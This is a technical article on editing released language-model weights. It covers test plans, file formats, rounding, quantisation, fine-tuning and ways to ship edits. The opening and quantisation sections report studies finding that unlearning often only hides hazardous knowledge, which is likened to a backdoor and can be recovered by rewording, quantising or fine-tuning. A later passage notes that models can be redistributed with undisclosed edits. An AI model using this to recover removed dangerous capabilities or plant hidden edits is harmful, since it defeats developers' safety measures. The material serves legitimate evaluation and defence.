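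In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had altered to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, comparing individual neurons before and after the change. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. They liken the mechanism to a backdoor, a special response that certain inputs trigger. Here the trigger is presumably the hazardous topic itself. *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research study with similar findings. Models that seemed to have forgotten something on standard tests gave different results when the researchers changed the questions.

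The structure of networks makes this outcome likely. Shone and Dunlap found that a model recalls a fact through several paths, so an edit can block one and leave others intact. The ICLR essay similarly describes forgetting in networks as closer to suppression than deletion.

In an executable, it can be enough to hide harmful code without removing it. Chen's patch for the Windows 95 sound driver left most of the harmful instructions in the file, where they did nothing unless execution reached them another way, and Chen could have overwritten them with no-operations. In a neural network, the weights that hold the unwanted knowledge also serve other purposes, so an editor can't blank them out. The editor also has no list of jumps to check for remaining routes to that knowledge.

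Whether leftover traces of the old knowledge or capability count as failure depends on the edit's purpose. If the edit is meant to make a model name Mexico's current president, traces of the previous one do no harm, provided that the new answer is stable. But an edit meant to remove a dangerous capability before the weights are published has failed if the capability is still hidden in them.

### A test plan

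An editor should write down the expected answers before making the edit, because it is tempting afterwards to accept whatever the model produces. The following tests go from narrowest to broadest and use the president of Mexico as an example.

1. Start with the target. Ask "Who is the president of Mexico?" and let the model answer freely, with the token limit and settings that users will have. Run the unedited model on the same prompts for comparison. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026), which repeats the Qwen experiment with Anthropic's Claude as the editor, also gives both versions the same random numbers, so that luck affects them equally.

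2. Try rewordings that played no part in making the edit. "Who currently leads Mexico?" is an easy one. A request for a short speech introducing the president is harder, since the name has to appear without a direct question.

3. Test related facts in two groups. The president's birthplace should change with the edit, while the capital of Mexico and the name of the president in 2020 should not. Leave out facts that the unedited model didn't know, because a wrong answer about them proves nothing.

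4. Test unrelated abilities, such as mathematics, programming and ordinary conversation, with more than one measure. Koltcov and colleagues cut neurons from a model while preserving one classification score. One version kept that score on the held-out data, but the share of its written answers that named a valid emotion fell from 39% to 2%. The sample also has to be large. If $n$ randomly chosen prompts show no change at all, the true rate of change could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), so 300 clean results rule out only rates above 1%. For a model with earlier edits, compare with the original release, because damage accumulates. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit weights, concludes that current models still lack the precision to fix a fault without serious collateral damage.

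5. Make random edits of equal size, in the same matrices, with the same number of changed weights and the same overall magnitude. One is too few. If an edit were no better than random, it would still come first among itself and three random ones a quarter of the time. With 19 random ones the chance is one in 20. Add a prompt, a change of settings and a standard fitting method to the comparison, since these are harder to beat.

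6. Repeat the tests on held-out data that the editor, human or AI, has never seen. Suppose an agent tries 50 edits on 50 practice problems, and every edit leaves the true success rate at 50% but reshuffles which problems the model gets right. The best of the 50 will typically score about 66%. Koltcov and colleagues saw a milder form of this. Three of the agent's eight final versions on the equation tasks missed their requirements on the test set, and all three had met them in practice by less than the value of one problem.

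7. Train copies of the edited model further on ordinary data, as later users might, and run the earlier tests again. According to *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026), a growing number of studies show that knowledge removed by changing weights in place comes back after later training, because those weights also serve general abilities. The paper's own approach is to move hazardous knowledge into separate experts that a developer can delete. If the old president's name returns, the correction was fragile. If hazardous knowledge returns faster than a model that never had it could learn it, the edit had probably hidden it. The editor of an open-weight model can't choose what training others will do, so this test should cover several kinds.

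## Applying and distributing an edit to a released model

An edit that has passed its tests is still only a changed matrix in memory. To distribute it, the editor has to save it to a file, and people who already have the original release have to get that file and apply it.

### How a weights file is laid out

Many developers publish weights in the safetensors format. According to its documentation, *Crate safetensors* on docs.rs, a file has three parts. The first eight bytes give the length of the header. The header is text that lists each matrix's name, number type and dimensions, and where its data begin and end, counted from the start of the data section. The data section holds the numbers.

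An article on Zenn, a Japanese site for programmers, prints the header of the small model SmolLM-135M. It is 30,368 bytes long, so the data start at byte 30,376. The first matrix has 49,152 rows and 576 columns of four-byte numbers, stored row by row. The number in row $r$ and column $c$, counting from zero, therefore starts at byte

$$30{,}376 + 4\,(576\,r + c)$$

Every number in a weight matrix takes up the same space whatever its value, so overwriting one doesn't move the others. Microsoft's patcher had to find five spare bytes in each caller to pass one extra parameter. A model editor doesn't have to find extra space as long as the matrix keeps its shape.

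Adding a matrix, such as one for a conditional path, lengthens the header and pushes the data section back. The listed positions stay correct because they are measured from the start of that section, but the software has to rewrite the whole file. The format allows spaces at the end of the header, so a small addition might fit there, much as a patch can use the padding between functions. mmapped.blog's *Transposing tensor files* suggests moving the header to fix this and other minor design flaws.

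The second MLP matrix in each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B has 1,536 rows and 8,960 columns. It uses bf16, a format with two bytes per number, so each row takes up 17,920 bytes. A neuron's column has 1,536 numbers spaced 17,920 bytes apart, so editing it changes 3,072 bytes in 1,536 separate places.

A rank-one edit can change all 13.8 million numbers in the matrix, or 27.5 MB. But the change is a column vector times a row vector, so sending those two vectors is enough. They contain 1,536 + 8,960 = 10,496 numbers and take up about 21 KB.

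### Changes too small to store

A bf16 number keeps only eight significant binary digits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) gives the distance between neighbouring values near a weight $w$ as

$$2^{\lfloor \log_2 |w| \rfloor - 7}$$

Near 0.02, adjacent bfloat16 values are $2^{-13}$, or about 0.00012, apart. Suppose a file contains the value 0.02002, whose upper neighbour is 0.02014. Adding 0.00005 gives 0.02007, which rounds back to 0.02002, so the change is lost. Adding 0.00007 gives 0.02009, which rounds up to 0.02014, so the stored value increases by 0.00012 instead.

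Rounding is more likely to erase an edit that is spread over many weights. Suppose all 8,960 neurons have an activation of 1 and the edit has to raise one output by 0.448. Spreading the edit evenly adds 0.00005 to each weight, and rounding removes that change entirely from weights near 0.02. If the whole change is made to one weight, the rounding error is at most about 0.001.

Rounding can also erase changes during training. Singh (2026), in *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates*, studied models that control robots. Some popular training programs add each update directly to bf16 weights, without keeping a more precise copy. With one model, π0.5, rounding erased at least 95% of the individual updates at every check. The trained model succeeded in 89.0% of attempts at a set of tasks, compared with 97.7% when training used 32-bit weights. At a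 tenth of the learning rate, the success rates were 5.1% with bf16 weights and 80.9% with 32-bit weights. The training loss fell in every case, so it did not reveal the problem.

An editor should add up changes in 32 bits and round once at the end. A thousand edits that each add 0.00005 to a weight add up to 0.05, but if the software rounds after each one, the weight may not change at all. The 16-bit format fp16 is also more precise than bf16, with values eight times closer together near a typical weight. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026) reports a test in which four training steps changed 9.21% of the weights in fp16 and 1.16% in bf16.

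### What quantisation does to an edit

Users often quantise a model, storing its weights in fewer bits, typically eight or four, to save memory. In the simplest version, the software divides a range of values into equal steps and stores the number of the step nearest each weight. If a group of weights lies between −0.06 and 0.06, four bits allow 15 steps of 0.008. Adding 0.0005 to a weight then changes the stored number only if the weight was less than 0.0005 below a rounding boundary, as about one weight in 16 is.

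If a model's weights are spread evenly between the rounding boundaries, quantisation makes an edit noisier but doesn't cancel it. With a step of 0.008 and an intended change of 0.0005, about one weight in 16 crosses a boundary. Each of those weights moves by the full 0.008, 16 times the intended amount, so the average change is still 0.0005. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) overlooks these weights when it says that the quantised model is the same as the quantised original if most stored numbers stay the same.

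If the model is already in four bits before the edit, however, every weight starts exactly on a storable value, as in the bf16 example. So any change smaller than half a step, here 0.004, disappears when the software stores the weight again.

In *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024) edited Llama 3 8B with MEMIT and two kinds of fine-tuning, 50 facts at a time, and quantised the model before or after editing. Edits got worse with fewer bits, with the steepest losses between four bits and two. Editing first worked better with one quantisation method, GPTQ, but quantising first worked better with another, AWQ.

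Unlearning seems to be more fragile. In *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), models trained to forget a set of news articles kept about 13% of the knowledge on average at full precision, and about 54% after four-bit quantisation. The paper's explanation is that forgetting often works only within a narrow range of weight values, so a small change to the weights brings the knowledge back. The result fits Shone and Dunlap's finding that most unlearning methods hide knowledge instead of removing it.

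Other methods hold up better at lower precision. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) makes larger changes in fewer layers, so that more weights cross a boundary. Fewer than 1% of weights crossed one with two ordinary methods that changed the whole of a small Llama model. *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) reports that its main forgetting score fell only from 0.770 to 0.762 when the edited model went from 16 bits to eight.

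In *CACHE-UK*, Lakra and Feng (2026) tested four existing editing methods, including ROME and MEMIT, on a four-bit model with three billion weights. The methods succeeded on almost every edited question about British companies but on only 12–22% of rewordings. Lakra and Feng blame quantisation for the poor generalisation, but they did not run the same test at full precision. The success on the edited questions also shows that rounding did not erase the edits, so the poor generalisation could have another cause.

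A simple precaution is to leave the edited part unquantised. *MobiEdit* (2025), a system for editing models on phones, keeps the edited layer in floating point and quantises the rest.

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds new facts to a four-bit release without moving any weight far enough to change the rounded number stored for it. On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, the method taught the models 83–99% of a collection of real facts. The update is a separate file. Quantising the updated model again with the original settings gives back the released numbers exactly, but it also removes the new facts. Being able to recover those numbers matters to organisations whose test reports and certificates refer to one exact file. The updated model still behaves differently, so the old test results don't apply to it.

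### What later fine-tuning does to an edit

Many users fine-tune a released model for their own purposes. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, edited models with facts from zsRE and then trained them on common-sense questions that had nothing to do with the edits. The table shows the success rate of 1,000 edits:

| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After training all weights |
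|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Training all the weights left MEMIT's edits almost intact in GPT-J and GPT-2 XL but destroyed most of AlphaEdit's in the other two rows. Cheng and colleagues suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are vulnerable because they are stored in directions that ordinary inputs barely activate, so nothing in training on ordinary text preserves them.

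Fine-tuning makes models lose unedited facts too, so *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Wen and Zhang, 2025) compared 50 edited facts with 100 that GPT-2 XL had learned in its original training. About 80% of the original facts remained after editing, and that share hardly changed during fine-tuning. The model lost more of the edited facts, especially those edited with ROME and MEMIT.

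It is less clear how to protect an edit. Wen and Zhang found that edited facts lasted as well as original ones when they trained only the layers after the 40th of GPT-2 XL's 48, far from the edit. But Cheng and colleagues found that training only the unedited layers erased more edits than training every layer, so freezing the edited layer does not guarantee that an edit will survive. The results may differ because Wen and Zhang trained only a few layers at the end of the network, while an edit near the start depends on every layer that uses its output.

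### Ways to ship an edit

An editor can publish the whole changed model, only the changed part, or an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays separate while the model runs. For a rank-one edit to the Qwen matrix, the options are:

| What the editor publishes | Size | What the user needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 3.1 GB | Nothing new | Return to the old file |
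| The new matrix | 27.5 MB | The right base model | Put back the old matrix |
| The two vectors, to add to the matrix | 21 KB | The right base model and the same rounding rules | Put back the old matrix |
| The two vectors, as an adapter | 21 KB | The right base model and software that loads adapters | Remove the adapter |

The third option can produce slightly different models on different computers. One program might round each product to bf16 before adding it to the matrix, while another rounds only the sum.

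An adapter avoids the problem of small changes because the software never adds them to the stored weights. For each token, the software multiplies the input by the adapter's row vector to get a single number, scales the column vector by that number, and adds the result to the matrix's output. This takes about 10,500 extra multiplications, compared with 13.8 million for the matrix. Adapters also tolerate quantisation well. *LadderEdit* (2026) stored 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B as separate adapters, and quantising them to eight bits lowered the average score only from 0.94 to 0.93.

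The editor can also publish instructions for making the edit. *BrainSurgery* (Barmina, Pirchert and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that carries out a written plan. The plan lists the input files, the operations to perform, such as copying, scaling, adding and multiplying matrices, and where to save the result. It can also include checks, for example that a matrix has the expected shape, and the tool stops without saving if one fails. A plan for a rank-one edit could multiply the two vectors and add the product to the matrix. Anyone with the same inputs can then repeat the edit, and a reviewer can read the plan to see what the edit does.

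Barmina and colleagues tested 13 cases with a separate program. Every output was correct, and all 664 matrices and vectors that the plans were not supposed to change remained identical to the last byte. Saving is less safe, because the tool left an incomplete model behind when they interrupted it. Users should therefore save to a new location and check the result before replacing anything. The tool also doesn't preserve custom notes in the safetensors header, so the header is a poor place for the only record of an edit.

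### An edit of about a kilobyte

Edits to some models can be distributed in much smaller files. Bonsai 8B stores each weight as a single bit, which stands for plus or minus a scale shared by a group of 128 weights. In *Bankai*, Saravanan (2026) edits this model by flipping bits with XOR, which reverses a bit wherever a mask contains a 1. Each edit, which Saravanan calls a patch, flips entire rows of 4,096 bits.

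A search program flips one row at a time and keeps the flip if it improves the model's preference for the right answers on practice questions without making it worse on a few control questions. Using 60 practice questions in mathematics, it chose 93 rows in 67 minutes on an Apple computer with an M3 chip. Those rows contain 380,928 bits, or 0.007% of the bits in the MLP blocks. Three four-byte numbers identify each row, so the edit fits in 1,116 bytes. The readable text file that lists the rows and names the base model is several times larger.

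On 30 new questions of the same kinds, the edited model correctly answered 4 of the 17 that the original had got wrong, and it still answered all 13 of the others correctly. An earlier edit, made with only six practice questions, was tested on 90 new questions. It fixed 2 wrong answers and made 5 right answers wrong. XOR lets people combine edit files in any order, but the edits' effects on the model still interfere. Two edits together worked less well than either alone, although they had no rows in common.

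In a follow-up project, *Neagari*, sbenjam1n (2026) examined 2,252 flips accepted by a similar search and found that 99.96% changed none of the model's top answers. The edited model showed no significant gain on any of four benchmarks. On a smaller Bonsai model, an edit trained on two prompts corrected 6 of 78 similar failures, all in the two subject areas it was trained on. Bankai shows that edit files can be small and reversible, but it has not yet shown that they can teach a model much.

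### Matching the base model and undoing the edit

A difference file is valid only for the exact weights it was made from. Software can apply the two vectors to any matrix of the right shape, including one from another version of the model, without crashing. Chen's patch record for the Windows 95 driver listed the old bytes next to the new ones to prevent this kind of mistake. An edit file can do the same with a checksum, a short number computed from all the bytes of a file. One checksum confirms that the user has the right base model, and a second that applying the edit gave the editor's exact result. It helps to compute them for each matrix separately, because splitting a model into several files changes the file checksums but not the numbers in the matrices.

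A checksum also guards against applying an edit twice, which has different effects depending on the format. Overwriting a matrix with the same values changes nothing, while repeating an XOR undoes the edit. Adding the vectors again doubles the change, so in the earlier two-dimensional example the output for (1, 0) would become (−1, 2) instead of (0, 1).

Anyone who can replace a file can usually replace a checksum published next to it. A digital signature is stronger because only the holder of a private key can produce it, and anyone can verify it with the matching public key. People can redistribute a model with undisclosed edits under a trusted name, so users should get the public key from the original developer rather than the download page. A valid signature shows only who approved the file, so tests are still needed to check whether the edit works.

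Subtracting an edit doesn't always restore the original weights. Suppose a bf16 weight is 0.0005 and the edit adds 0.5. The sum, 0.5005, rounds to 0.5, so subtracting 0.5 leaves 0 instead of 0.0005. Barmina and colleagues saw a similar loss when they halved the weights of four models in fp16 and then doubled them. In the largest model, with 12 billion weights, only 398 of 544 matrices and vectors came back unchanged, and the model answered 21 of 70 prompts differently. The same test in 32-bit precision restored every weight exactly.

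The safe way to undo an edit is to keep the old values, which take up 3,072 bytes for one column. An XOR of the old and new bytes also works in any number format, since applying it again restores every bit. If later edits depend on the one being removed, the editor has to recompute the remaining edits from the original weights.

### Copies that never receive the edit

Publishing an edit doesn't change existing copies of a model. A company can send a patch through its program's updater, as the startup with the unfinished version did, but downloaded weights usually have no updater. People may have quantised the model, merged it with others or fine-tuned it, and then published the result. On 16 October 2026, Singh counted 8,196 public models on Hugging Face whose uploaders had tagged them as fine-tunes of SmolVLA, a robot-control model. An edit to SmolVLA would not change any of these models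 unless their owners applied it or repeated their fine-tuning on the edited version.

The original edit may not fit these fine-tunes either. Singh compared six matrices in 40 of them with the base model and found that typically only 22% of the numbers were still identical. No checksum of the base would match, so each owner would have to compute and test the edit again. Uploaders choose the tags, which can be wrong, so the comparison is also useful for tracing where a model came from. A model trained from scratch shared only 0.1% of its numbers with the base.

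Developers who fine-tune an edited model may lose the correction without noticing, or pass on an edit they don't know about. The editor can help by publishing the questions used to test the edit, so that developers can check whether it is present in their own model.

### Choosing between an edit, an adapter and retraining

A direct edit suits a narrow correction, such as changing a few facts, when the model has to run in existing software that can't load anything extra. It is also reasonable for a developer who was going to publish a new version anyway. The editor should test the edited model in the format people will use, which is often quantised.

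An adapter is usually the better choice if the correction may need to be withdrawn, if different customers need different versions, or if the base model is already quantized to four bits. It leaves the certified file unchanged. But users can leave the adapter out, so it cannot enforce a restriction on an open-weight model. For facts that change every week, looking them up and putting them in the prompt is often simpler still. In the RippleEdits tests, putting facts in the prompt also handled the consequences of a change better than weight edits did.

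Retraining or broad fine-tuning makes more sense than an edit when the change concerns a general behavior, or when many related answers have to change together. To keep a dangerous capability out of an open-weight model, the developer has to act before release, because copies of the first version will stay in circulation after any later update.
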